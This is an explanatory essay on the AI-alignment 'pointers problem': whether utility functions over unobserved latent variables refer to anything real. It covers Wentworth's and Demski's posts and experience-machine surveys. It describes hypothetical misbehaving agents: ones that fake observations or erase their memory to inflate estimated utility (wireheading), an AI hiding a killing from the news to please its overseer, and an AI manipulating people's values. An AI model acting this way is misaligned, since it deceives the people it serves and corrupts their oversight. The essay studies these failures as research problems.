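# The pointers problem: what a utility function over latent variables refers to

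## What is a latent variable, and how can a utility function depend on one?

The pointers problem is the problem of saying what, if anything, the variables in an agent's model of the world correspond to outside that model, and what such a correspondence would consist in. It arises because people never observe most of what they value. Someone who wants her friends to be happy, for example, infers their happiness from their faces and what they tell her. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), set out the problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He was concerned with machines that would act on human values while describing the world in their own terms. He took the name from earlier posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. The ideas behind the problem are older than the name and come from statistics, decision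 theory and the mathematics of learning agents.

### World models, observables and latents

A world model is the internal probabilistic model an agent uses to predict its observations and the effects of its actions. Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings and try out actions on them before acting. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) points out that researchers still have no agreed definition, and that people in robotics, video generation and reinforcement learning use the term for different systems. The team describes a world model as covering the hidden state of the environment, how that state produces observations, and how actions change it.

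In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) represents the same parts with symbols. At each step the world is in some state z, which the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation x, a noisy and incomplete function of z, and chooses an action a. Its world model is a pair (p, T), where p gives the probabilities linking states to observations and T gives the probabilities of the next state, given the current state and action. The real world may not match (p, T). In Levine's example, a pizza drone with a perfectly friendly goal sets the pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address.

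An observable is a variable whose value the agent receives directly through its senses or inputs. A latent variable, or latent, is a variable in the agent's world model that the agent infers and never observes directly. For a human, the observables are something like the light reaching the retina and the vibrations reaching the ear, so nearly everything a person would list as being in the room, such as a chair, is latent.

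A world model's ontology is the set of variables, objects and states it uses to describe the world. Two agents with different ontologies can predict much the same observations. For example, a modern doctor would attribute a child's fever to a virus and a medieval physician would attribute it to an imbalance of humours, but both would expect the child's forehead to be hot.

### A friend who may be happy

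Take a very small world model, with one latent and one observable. The latent H is whether a friend is happy, and the observable S is whether the agent sees her smile. According to the model she is happy with probability 0.6. If she is happy she smiles with probability 0.9, and if she is not she smiles anyway with probability 0.3, out of politeness perhaps. That makes four possible cases:

| | Smile | No smile |
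|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Not happy | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |

The agent also has a utility function u, a rule that assigns a number to each way things could be, with higher numbers for what the agent prefers. Here u is 1 if the friend is happy and 0 otherwise. The smile does not enter into it. (The choice of 1 and 0 is a convention. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences among gambles satisfy four consistency axioms behaves as if it maximised the average of some utility function, and the axioms leave the zero point and the unit of that function open.)

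Suppose the agent sees her smile. The two cases in which she smiles have a total probability of 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66, and she is happy in the first, so the probability that she is happy is now 0.54/0.66, or about 0.82. Because u is 1 exactly when she is happy, this is also the agent's estimated utility, meaning its expected utility given what it has seen. If she had not smiled, the estimate would have been 0.06/0.34, or about 0.18.

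True utility is the value of u at the actual values of the latents. In this example it is either 0 or 1, and the estimate of 0.82 reflects the agent's uncertainty about the friend. The agent may never learn the true utility. If the friend emigrates that afternoon and never writes, the estimate can stay at 0.82 permanently.

The definition of true utility applies only if the latents have actual values. The example stipulates this by assuming that she is either happy or not. It is much harder to say whether the latents in a real person's head have actual values, and the pointers problem depends on the answer.

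### Acting on something unseen

To choose actions, the agent needs to know which variables affect which. A causal graph records this. Each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to their direct effects without forming cycles. Each node also has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of its direct causes. The friend's graph has one arrow, from H to S.

The direction of the arrow matters when somebody intervenes. An intervention replaces the usual mechanism behind one variable with a value chosen from outside, and leaves the other mechanisms alone. In Levine's example, seeing smoke raises the probability of a fire, but switching on a smoke machine does not. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(S = 1) for setting S to 1 by intervention. The probability of a complete case is a product with one factor per node, and *Sequential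 Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) defines do(S = 1) as deleting the factor for S. In the friend's case, this leaves only the factor for H, which is still 0.6. So if the agent merely sees a smile, the probability of happiness is 0.82, but if the agent produces the smile itself (by holding up a photograph, say), the probability stays at 0.6.

An agent that reasons this way picks the action a for which the following quantity is largest:

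E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

X stands for all the variables in the world model, both latent and observable, and u(X) is the utility of a complete assignment of values to them. A is the agent's action, and do(A = a) means that the agent sets it to option a. E is the expectation, which is the sum, over all possible assignments, of each assignment's utility times the probability the model gives it when the agent does a. Philosophers call this causal decision theory. Halpern and Piermont (2024) give it a foundation like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. If a person's preferences among interventions satisfy certain axioms, then there is a causal model, a probability distribution and a utility function such that she prefers one intervention to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

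Suppose the agent can cook the friend dinner, which according to its model raises the probability that she is happy from 0.6 to 0.8. The expected utility of cooking is 0.8 and that of doing nothing is 0.6, so the agent cooks. It needs only the probabilities that its model assigns to H under each action, not access to H itself, so a utility function can depend on a latent variable and still guide behaviour.

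### Three candidates for the input

A utility function could also depend on the observables, so that the agent values seeing a smile, or on the agent's own later estimates, so that it values being confident that its friend is happy. In everyday life, these usually agree with a utility function over the latent, which is the friend's actual happiness. But if the friend fakes a smile, the agent sees a smile and may become confident that its friend is happy even though the friend is not.

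The agent now has two more options. It can hold up the photograph and remember doing so, or hold up the photograph and then take a pill that erases the memory, so that it sees a smile and believes it is real. The table gives the expected score of each action under each kind of utility function.

| Action | Values the smile | Values its own estimate | Values the happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
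| Cook dinner | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fake the smile and remember | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fake the smile and forget | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

Only the agent that values her happiness cooks dinner. The agent that values the smile chooses the photograph, with or without the pill. The agent that values its own estimate wants the pill as well, because 0.82 is higher than the 0.80 it could get from dinner. A stronger pill that left it certain of her happiness would give it 1.

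The difference between valuing the estimate and valuing the happiness is easy to miss because both agents must choose using estimates. One agent estimates how likely its friend is to be happy, while the other estimates the probability it will later assign to her being happy. As long as the agent cannot tamper with its own memory or judgement, these two estimates are the same on average, as the first three rows of the table show.

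Much formal work defines an agent's goals over its observations. *Sequential Extensions* defines utility on the percept, which is what the agent receives after acting. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that Levine discusses alongside utility functions, represents a goal as a probability distribution over observations. For example, an agent whose goal puts nearly all the probability on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat.

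The worry about such agents has a standard form. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box" in 2011, a device through which an agent can rewrite its own observations before they reach it. They argued that an agent that receives its reward as part of its observations would use the box, and so would one whose goal is a condition on observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, remarks that these arguments fall short of complete proofs, but he accepts the problem and proposes a way round it. The agent first infers a model q from its history h of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the model's internal states:

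u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

The formula sums over the possible sequences z of internal states of q, weighting each sequence's utility u_q(h, z) by the probability of z given the history. The 0.82 above is such a sum with two terms, one of which is zero. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs when they are out of sight. He is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges from his mental model, without observing them, that they are reasonably happy.

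He also works through a toy environment with three true-or-false variables. The agent observes two of them but never the third, and it scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can overwrite both observables, but doing so lowers its expected score. One of the variables departs from its regular pattern with probability 0.01 at each step, so old observations become less reliable, and an agent that overwrites its observables guesses the unseen variable less accurately. The history h also includes the agent's actions, so the agent cannot fake an observation and forget that it did. Hibbard demonstrates the result by example, without a general proof. He notes that in a fully deterministic environment, an agent that had already learned an accurate model would lose nothing by overwriting its observables.

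In his toy case, Hibbard calls the unseen variable r and its counterpart in the agent's learned model r′, and he points out that the utility function refers to r′. The agent almost certainly learns a model in which r′ tracks r, so the difference doesn't matter here.

### Many programs at once

An agent that starts out ignorant cannot rely on a single model. The usual idealisation of such an agent comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in the 1960s to predict observations with a weighted mixture of programs. Before any evidence comes in, a program's weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program that is ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. Programs that predict badly lose weight as observations arrive, and the mixture's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*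 (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes it as a Bayesian mixture over a very broad class of probabilistic programs. AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, uses an interactive version of the mixture to choose actions. The programs take the agent's actions as input and return percepts, each of which includes a reward, and AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and theorists use it as a limiting case. Every program in the mixture has its own internal states. One might track particles while another tracks people and their moods, and if they predict the same observations, the mixture does not need their internal states to correspond.

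This isn't a problem for AIXI itself, since its reward arrives with the percept, but it becomes one when somebody wants the agent to care about more than its input. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI's goal to utility functions over whole histories of actions and percepts, but these still concern only what passes between the agent and its environment. The LessWrong post *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* objects that AIXI would seize control of its input channel if it could, and proposes a utility function U(q, y) of a program q and the agent's sequence of actions y. Computing U would require working out everything that happens inside q and judging how desirable it is, for every program in the mixture.

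In the model above, the friend smiles with probability 0.66. A program that samples a smile with that probability, and has no other variable, makes the same prediction. So does a program in which she is in company half the time, and smiles with probability 0.9 in company and 0.42 alone. If the agent only ever observes a single smile or its absence, no evidence can separate the three, and the weighting by length favours the program with no variable that could represent her happiness. A longer record would help somewhat, because moods that last for days would produce runs of smiles, which a program that samples each smile independently would predict poorly. But many programs would fit the longer record too. *AI in a vat* (2025) treats world models as candidate mechanisms behind the same statistics of actions and outcomes, and its definition includes both models of the world itself and models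 whose states are only beliefs about the world. A utility function over those belief states would again be a function of estimates.

"Utility is 1 if H" has a definite value in the program with moods but no value in the program that only draws smiles. In the program about company, someone would have to decide whether it means anything. Levine raises the same difficulty about any model that a researcher recovers from an agent's behaviour, because the model uses some set of latent variables and one has to ask whose they are. For an agent with a mixture of models, one has to ask which program's states the utility function should be written in.

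## What exactly is the pointers problem?

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth says that his values seem unable to take a complete physical description of the world as their input, because people valued things long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Yet he also seems to care how the world is, not just how it looks to him. He asks how both can be true when the things he cares about are people, trees and cars, and he may be wrong about which such things exist.

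To make the question precise, he replaces the human with a textbook agent. Its world model is a causal graph, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility, E[u(X) | do(A = a)]. A fixed boundary separates it from the world, which researchers call a Cartesian boundary after Descartes's separation of mind and matter. Observations come in through one channel, actions go out through another, and nothing else crosses. A chess program is separated from its board in roughly this way, but a person's brain is part of the world and can be changed by a bump on the head.

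Wentworth knows that people are not like this agent. But the agent has no biases and no trouble with being part of the world it models, so any remaining difficulty must come from the form of its utility function. He accepts the limitation that his definition applies only within this one kind of model.

### Valuing what one never computes

No brain can store a separate estimate of every person and tree on Earth. Wentworth therefore has the agent evaluate its model lazily, a term from programming. A lazy program stores a rule for generating data and computes an item only when another step needs it. For example, one line of code can define the list of all even numbers, and the computer works out the thousandth only on request. Similarly, a world model can hold a general rule about what cities contain and how their residents live, and fill in a particular resident only when a question depends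 on her.

An agent can treat its utility function lazily too, as Wentworth explains in a later review of his own post. Suppose the agent cares about n people, X_i is the state of person i, and f gives the value of a state:

u(X) = f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … + f(Xₙ)

If a decision affects only the third person, every other term has the same expected value under option a as under option b, and drops out of the comparison:

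E[u(X) | do(a)] − E[u(X) | do(b)] = E[f(X₃) | do(a)] − E[f(X₃) | do(b)]

Let the third person be the friend who may be happy, and let n be eight billion. Cooking her dinner beats doing nothing by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 however happy everyone else is, so the agent can compare the two options without considering anyone else. Wentworth uses the same reasoning to explain how he can value the happiness of a random person in Mumbai whom he never thinks about. Nothing he does predictably affects that person, so the term for their happiness never enters his decisions.

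The cancellation depends on u being a sum. If u were the happiness of the worst-off person alive, the agent would have to know whether its friend was that person to tell whether dinner made any difference to u. Someone who cares about equality may well have a utility function like this. Even so, to choose between two options, an agent needs to know only how they differ, and they usually differ in very little.

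This is less true of a powerful helper. A person deciding what to cook changes one term of the sum, but an AI system that sets a country's drug policy changes millions, including many that the people it serves have never computed.

### What can go wrong for a helper

Wentworth's key assumption is that most variables in the agent's model are latent. Better reasoning would not change this, because even a perfect Bayesian could not deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it. So an AI system that tries to help the agent has to optimise a function of the agent's latents, and Wentworth lists several ways in which these can let it down:

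- A latent may have no counterpart in the AI's world model, or in the physical world. His usual example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts.
- The agent may never have estimated the latent, because nothing it had to decide ever called for an estimate.
- The agent's data may not settle the latent's value, as when someone hopes that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily.
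- The agent's model may simply be bad at predicting things.

A well-informed helper could make up for missing estimates and missing data. It might track down the person who disappeared and see how she is doing, and it could correct many of the agent's predictions. But when a latent has no counterpart, more searching won't help, because nobody has said what would count as finding it.

The AI and its designers also cannot read the agent's world model directly. They can observe the agent's behavior, and perhaps the low-level system that implements the agent, such as a brain. The agent can report some of what goes on inside it, but not always reliably.

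### The two halves of the definition

Wentworth then defines the problem with two questions. The first is "what functions of what variables (if any)" in the world or in somebody else's model match the agent's latent variables. The second is what it means for them to match.

He writes "functions of what variables" because a latent in one model may not match any single variable in another. For example, a cook's world model might have a latent for how hot the soup is, while a helper models the soup as a collection of molecules. The helper has no variable for heat, but it can use the speed of each molecule to compute the average energy of their random motion. That average, a function of very many of the helper's variables, is the obvious candidate for what the cook means. He adds "if any" because some latents may have no such candidate.

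Wentworth's question about meaning is what makes a candidate variable the right counterpart of a latent. Suppose a helper picks whichever variable most closely tracks the agent's own estimate of the latent. The agent's estimate of its friend's happiness was 0.82 after a smile and 0.18 without one. The smile itself tracks this estimate perfectly, so the helper would try to make the friend smile. Suppose the helper instead picks whatever in its model best explains the smiles. That might be the activity of a nerve in her face. Both rules give definite but wrong answers, so a list of matched variables is not enough without an account of what the matching should preserve. Wentworth wants that account in a form that could serve as an objective for an AI.

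The name comes from how the latents seem to the agent. In programming, a pointer is a value that gives the location of something stored elsewhere. A person experiences a tree as a thing in the world that she can learn about, not as a variable in her model, so the variable works like a pointer to the tree, and the tree is its referent. Some pointers lead to nothing, and Wentworth expects the same of some latents. For example, people have a concept of a perpetual motion machine, although there probably cannot be one. He thinks other latents, such as the one for trees, do have referents, because examining one tree reveals something about the next, and an alien with a very different world model could notice the same pattern.

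He argues that without an answer, it makes no sense to talk about an AI learning human values. He compares this to an AI learning to imitate grep, a standard program that searches text for a pattern. The AI could hardly do this if it had no access to text and no way of taking it as input. In the same way, an AI cannot learn a function of someone's latents unless it has some notion of what those latents are.

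### The dilemma

The medieval physician in the earlier example explains a fever by an imbalance of humours. Suppose he wants the child's humours to be in balance, and an AI with modern medical knowledge is trying to help him. If the AI adopted his model, it would know exactly what he wants, but it might bleed the child, because bleeding restores the balance according to that model. If it used its own model, which includes viruses and immune cells, it would make far better predictions, but it would have no variable for "balance of humours" to put into his utility function.

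Let X be the human's variables and Y the AI's. The expected utility E[u(X) | do(a)], computed with probabilities from the human's model, is well defined but may rest on bad predictions. If the AI uses its own probabilities instead, it has a better distribution over Y, but u does not take Y as an input. Wentworth calls it a type error, the programming term for passing a function the wrong kind of input, to speak of his values "actually being satisfied" outside his own model.

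The AI could avoid this problem if it had a function g that translated each state Y of its own model into a state of the human's model. Then u(g(Y)) would be well defined, and the AI could use its own predictions to maximise it. But choosing g is the pointers problem again, because we would have to say which translation is correct and why.

Demski replied in the comments under *The Pointers Problem* that using the human's model is less of a mistake than Wentworth suggests. He argues that a rational agent should want a helper to maximise expected utility as calculated with the agent's own beliefs, and that the agent has no reason to substitute somebody else's. If an AI believed that the moon was made of blue cheese, its plans would be untrustworthy even with a perfect utility function. The agent would still benefit from the AI's knowledge. If the agent's prior (its probabilities before it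 sees the evidence) would lead it to trust the AI's model, then an AI that reasoned from the same prior would trust that model too. He concludes that an AI has to learn a person's prior along with the person's values. He means the prior that people would endorse on reflection, since the beliefs one could extract from their behaviour are often poor.

This works if the prior is broad enough. A physician who gives some small probability to invisible living causes of disease could come to accept viruses with enough evidence, but no evidence could persuade one whose every hypothesis is about humours. Even the physician who changes his mind needs some way to translate his values into the new model, because he used to want the humours in balance and now believes there are none. So Demski explains who should decide when to abandon the old model, but not what u refers to afterwards.

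Demski also doubted that a general method for matching two models was possible or necessary, because he thinks the right way to handle a mismatch depends on the agent's own preferences. Wentworth, however, expects such a method to exist, as long as it is allowed to report failure in cases like the ghosts instead of returning a wrong match. He granted that deciding what to do after such a failure requires something beyond this method, and that there is no obviously correct answer.

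### Three failures with the same cause

Wentworth wanted to show that several familiar worries about AI systems come from this one source. In his opening example, an AI tries to learn what a person wants by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. One world is peaceful, another contains a mass killing that nobody reports, and in a third the same killing is on every front page. She has no time to study whole worlds, and the AI does not yet know to point out mass graves, so she ranks the peaceful world and the world with the hidden killing about equally, and the world with the reported killing below both. The AI may conclude that she wants to keep mass graves out of the news, and hiding a killing can be easier than preventing one.

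A natural explanation here is that the AI has optimised the person's estimate of her utility instead of the utility itself. As Wentworth points out, this explanation already assumes that the pointers problem has a solution. Her estimate can be wrong only if there is a true utility for it to differ from.

This resembles wireheading, in which an agent gains control of the signal that tells it how well it is doing. (The word recalls experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through electrodes.) The usual remedy is to evaluate plans before anyone carries them out. So the AI might stop showing pictures, describe the actions it could take, and ask the person to rank those. It would then be choosing the action a with the highest value of

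E[u(X) | do(AI's action = a)]

where the expectation uses the human's model, because only there is u defined. For an ideal reasoner with an accurate model and unlimited computing power, who knew where each of the AI's actions belonged in that model, this might work. A real person cannot work out all the consequences of what a powerful AI might do, and her model would mislead her about some of them even if she could. Some actions may not fit into her model at all. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which someone in premodern times would have had no way to place.

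Accuracy is hard to define for latent variables. People normally judge a model by how well it predicts observations. By that test, the three programs that each predicted a smile with probability 0.66 are equally accurate, although only one of them has a variable for the friend's happiness. To rank actions well, a person would need a model that is accurate about the latents, but it is unclear what that means for latents that may not correspond to anything.

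The last case concerns misspecified models, whose assumptions leave out or misdescribe something that matters. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had warned in *Latent Variables and Model Misspecification* that an AI inferring human values treats them as a latent variable in its own model of people, so if that model is wrong, the inferred values can be badly wrong too. For example, an AI whose model leaves out addiction might watch a man fail to give up smoking and infer that he prefers smoking to being healthy. A designer who noticed the omission could fix the model.

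Wentworth thinks the real difficulty is more severe. The *inputs* to the man's values are latent variables in his own model, which may be misspecified and which the designers can't choose or repair. Even an AI with a flawless model of the world would face the choice described above, because a model good enough to predict the world may not contain the variables the man cares about. How much this adds to Steinhardt's worry depends on how many of the things people value are like ghosts and how many are like trees. Wentworth gives clear cases of each but doesn't estimate how common each is.

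### Where the name and the question came from

Demski had been writing about "pointers" to value for some years. His *Stable Pointers to Value* dates from 2017, according to the bibliography of *Embedded Agency* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. He described an AI that tries to do whatever an ideal human society would decide after long deliberation. If the AI finds that this imagined society contains an exact copy of the AI, and that it can influence what the society decides, it has a reason to steer the deliberation towards goals that are easy to satisfy. The problem here is more manipulation than a difference in ontology.

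Wentworth reached the question by other routes. Earlier in 2020, in *Pointing to a Flower*, he had asked how to write code that picks out a particular flower in a molecular simulation of a garden, and keeps picking it out as the flower grows and its molecules are replaced. Later that year he read economists on why firms exist and how they align their employees' incentives. He found most of it unhelpful, but he remembered the point that sometimes nobody can tell what happened, even in hindsight, so nobody can assign blame or settle a bet. He saw that people may also be unable to tell how good an outcome was. For example, people who pay to have their names etched on a plaque and sent out of the solar system care whether the names are really on it, but someone could leave them off and the customers might never know. Once he had stopped assuming that an agent eventually learns its own utility,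 he could easily consider utility functions whose inputs correspond to nothing observable.

Wentworth borrowed Demski's name for the problem but said he was not completely sure that they meant the same thing. Demski confirmed in the comments that they did. He thought Wentworth's framing was clearer because it showed a direct conflict between caring about latent variables in a model and caring about how things really are. He also found it close to earlier writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders.

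Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, called the question important in her review of *The Pointers Problem*, but found it very similar to one that Peter de Blanc had raised in 2011 under the name "ontological crisis". De Blanc's problem, as Kosoy summarises it in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, is to translate a reward function from one ontology into another. His version has a single agent that replaces its own model, while Wentworth's has a human and an AI with different models. Both require a map between two sets of variables. Wentworth's version adds a practical obstacle, because the AI can't inspect the human's model the way an agent can inspect its own old one.

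Kosoy's main criticism was that Wentworth gives the human a fixed world model. People learn, so a seemingly wrong model is better understood as a prior over many models. This makes it less paradoxical that someone's values refer to a mistaken picture of the world, but it also requires the utility function to make sense in every model the prior allows.

### Demski's five problems

Readers interpreted Wentworth's post in different ways, and in January 2021 Demski published a guide to these interpretations, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. He discusses Goodhart's law as background, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once somebody optimises it hard. He argues that a roughly correct value function is therefore almost never good enough. He then separates five problems that people had been discussing under one name.

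**Ontology mismatch** is the problem Wentworth mainly had in mind. Even with a perfect description of someone's values and beliefs, an AI would not automatically know how to act on them, because they refer to variables that its own model may lack. Demski traces this to people using latent variables in two ways. They adopt a latent because it makes prediction easier, for instance by replacing many correlations among symptoms with a single illness, and may then come to care about its value as if it were a further fact about the world. An AI with more memory might not need the latent.

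Wentworth's post is also partly about what Demski calls **amplified values**. People cannot examine a whole world before judging it, so a world chosen for how good it looks to them may be terrible in the parts they did not examine. It would be better to optimise for the judgement they would reach with more time and ability, but that requires specifying what that judgement is. Proposals include debate, in which two AI systems argue for and against an option in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with help from assistants who have such help themselves. Demski says that any proposal needs both an abstract definition of the better judgement and a practical method for reaching it.

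Wentworth commented that Demski's description, which was about evaluating values more precisely, missed something. If agents evaluate lazily, people probably never evaluate their values at all and only compare options that differ in fairly simple ways. Amplification would then have to help them compare options that differ in much more complicated ways. The AI system setting drug policy would need comparisons of this kind.

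The **compressed pointer** problem is how to give a system some small piece of information, such as a training objective, that leads it to learn the rest of human values, since nobody can write them out in full. The system's own goal could then be much simpler than human values, perhaps just to cooperate with whatever people turn out to want. The **identifiability** problem is that the evidence may not determine what people want. Demski cites Stuart Armstrong's result that behaviour always fits too many combinations of values and irrationality, and that a preference for simple explanations does not help. The same behaviour could even come from someone with exactly opposite values who pursues them as badly as possible.

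Demski divides the remaining issue, **manipulation**, into an easy problem and a hard one. In the easy problem, the AI deceives itself, as the agent that valued its own estimate did when it took the pill. Designers can avoid this by having the AI judge each plan with its current utility function. In the hard problem, the AI is still uncertain about human values and can influence them, so it has a reason to make people want things that are easy to provide.

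One proposed remedy, which Demski thinks comes from Armstrong, is to delete the manipulative causal paths from the AI's model before it makes a decision. Demski gives an example where this goes wrong. Sally and Ben are in the same room, hear the same words from an AI, and are equally easy to sway. If the AI must plan as though Sally could not be swayed, it will wrongly predict that they will react differently, and its plans may make no sense. It is also unclear how to decide which paths are manipulative.

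Demski admits that the five problems together make up nearly all of outer alignment, the task of specifying an objective that captures what people want. He prefers to treat the pointers problem as one way of looking at that task, focused on how to direct a system at things whose existence may be in doubt.

Wentworth clarified what the problem covers in his comment section, replying to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who thought that a capable system would understand what people mean anyway. Wentworth answered that the problem includes both whether the AI has a counterpart for a human concept and how to specify that counterpart well enough to use it as a target, excluding everything that merely resembles it. He considers how to make a system pursue the specified target a separate problem.

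## Are human values functions of latent variables?

Wentworth's problem arises only if people's values depend on things they never observe. This premise combines the claim that an ideal reasoner can have a utility function over latents and still act sensibly with the claim that people's values have this form, at least roughly. The agent that cooked its friend dinner shows that the first claim is true. The second could still be false, because a person might value only how things seem to her, or have no stable values at all. The ideal agent would then be a poor model of her.

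### The everyday case

People send money to earthquake victims they will never meet. They buy life insurance, though they won't be alive to see it pay out. They also mind being deceived about the people they love, even when the deception is pleasant. Imagine that a mother must choose between two futures and will then forget that she chose. In one, her daughter flourishes abroad but the mother believes she has died. In the other, the daughter dies and a company sends the mother cheerful letters in the daughter's name for the rest of the mother's life. The second future gives the mother better observations and a higher estimate of her daughter's happiness, but few parents would probably choose it.

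One reader of *The Pointers Problem* objected that people's behaviour is evidence against this view. People in rich countries give very little even though they know that billions are poor, so perhaps they value a flattering picture of themselves. Small gifts are weak evidence for that, because they could just as well come from people who care a little about strangers' happiness. But some donors probably do give for the sake of their self-image. Economists call this motive "warm glow". A donor with no other motive would be just as satisfied with a charity that faked its results, provided she never found out.

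People's statements on the question are not very reliable either. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, mentions asking people without philosophical training whether an event can make your life go better or worse if you never experience its effects. They answer confidently, but often contradict themselves when he asks about being insulted behind your back.

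### Do people value only how things seem?

Another reader gave a more careful version of the sceptical view, in which people want their friends to be happy, and not just to seem happy, because a faked happiness will probably be found out, and the truth will hurt. On this view, a friend's happiness matters as a means to one's own later estimates of it, much as saving money is a means to later comfort.

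This would explain a lot of ordinary behaviour, since accurate beliefs usually protect against nasty surprises later. The two views make different predictions when an illusion can never be discovered. That is why the agent that valued its own estimate wanted the pill in the earlier example, and why such an agent would choose the letters. The reader also considered a friend who admits, after a year, that she was miserable throughout but is now well. The news is upsetting, which the reader explains by saying that people also care about their estimates of the past. But an agent that cared only about estimates lost nothing during that year. It should wish that she had kept quiet, whereas most people would wish that they had noticed and helped.

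A third reader concluded that evolution gave humans values only over their estimates, since deceived people are perfectly content. But contentment after being deceived is a poor test of what people value. An agent chooses with the values it has before it acts, so the better test is how people rank the deception in advance.

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known test of this in 1974. His experience machine can give you any experience you like while you float in a tank. In his 1989 version, you would enter for life and forget having done so, and machines are available to everyone, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick presumed that nearly everyone would refuse. He took this to mean that people want to do certain things, not only to experience doing them.

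His target was hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life good for the person living it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the most convincing form of his argument is that contact with reality matters to most people, and the best explanation is that it really is valuable. The pointers problem depends only on the claim that it matters to them. If people care how the world is, a helper has to keep track of the world for them, whether or not they are right to care.

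### The survey experiments

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, Felipe de Brigard (2010) suspected that refusals came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, so he reversed the scenario. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and to decide whether to unplug. He told one group nothing about the life that awaited them, a second that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

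Weijers put Nozick's original question to first-year students and compared it with a version meant to be free of bias. In that version, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches, and must now settle in one or the other. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, kept Boris but stipulated that he would be equally happy either way. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of conference slides that has not been peer reviewed, Weijers (2018) again asked people about themselves. In one version of that survey, all their friends and family have already entered machines of their own.

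| Study | Participants | Scenario | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | 79 | Nozick's original | 84% |
| De Brigard | 24 | Leave the machine for an unknown life | 54% |
| De Brigard | 24 | Leave the machine for prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | 24 | Leave the machine for Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers (2013) | 82 | Boris, happier in the machine | about 45% |
| Rowland | 81 | Boris, equally happy in both | 90% |
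| Weijers (2018) | 140 | Enter a machine alone | 58% |
| Weijers (2018) | 101 | The same, with friends and family already in machines | 32% |

Nozick was clearly too confident. De Brigard went further and concluded that the usual reaction to the machine is no evidence that people value being in touch with reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, defends the same view, adding risk aversion as a possible cause and pointing to users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning there. (The other characters in Second Life have real people behind them, so its users may still care about something real.)

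His sample is too small to support so strong a conclusion. With 13 of 24 students choosing the unknown life, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to about 72%. Reversing the scenario also doesn't remove the bias, which, as Rowland points out, now favours the machine because the machine is the status quo. If that bias were the only influence, most of the students offered an unknown life should have stayed in the machine, but about half left. When De Brigard stressed that life outside was not at all like the life they knew, the share preferring the machine rose to 59%. The philosopher Basil Smith got 71% with a similar scenario and a more varied sample. Smith also noticed that unplugging means abandoning everyone you know. A student who stays for that reason is attached to particular people, which is different from preferring pleasure to reality, although in this story the people may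 not exist. At the other extreme, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, a few would choose reality even if it was prison.

Weijers's first Boris scenario avoids most of the status quo bias, but the machine in it gives Boris a much more enjoyable life. Someone who values both pleasure and reality could recommend the machine because they think the extra pleasure outweighs the loss of contact with reality. Rowland argues that many people think this way, and De Brigard's results fit this, since students were much more willing to leave the machine for a life in Monaco than for one in prison. When both lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 participants chose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

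The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study badly flawed because it offered no way to answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland's reply was that only one of the 73 participants, when explaining their choices, wrote that it made no difference. People who were truly indifferent should also have split roughly evenly between the boxes. A different worry is that choosing reality took nothing away from Boris, so even a faint suspicion that reality matters was reason enough to choose it. This seems to me to limit the result more than it refutes it.

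Rowland's survey shows that most people give reality some weight, and Weijers's shows that many would trade it for enough pleasure. A utility function with one term for reality and another for pleasure would produce both results.

All the Boris questions, and Weijers's later ones, ask what is best for one person and tell participants to ignore the effects on family and friends. Many people struggle to do this. Some of Weijers's students refused the machine because they had responsibilities to others, and philosophers in a 2018 study by Guido Löhr wrote that they could not ignore a husband, a son or a girlfriend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such answers as failures to follow the instructions, which is fair in a debate about hedonism. But they are the most relevant answers for the pointers problem, because a husband's welfare is a latent variable in his wife's world model.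 Even a hedonist who wants other people to feel pleasure has to infer whether they do. So even if De Brigard is entirely right about what makes a life good for the person living it, most of what people value would still be latent.

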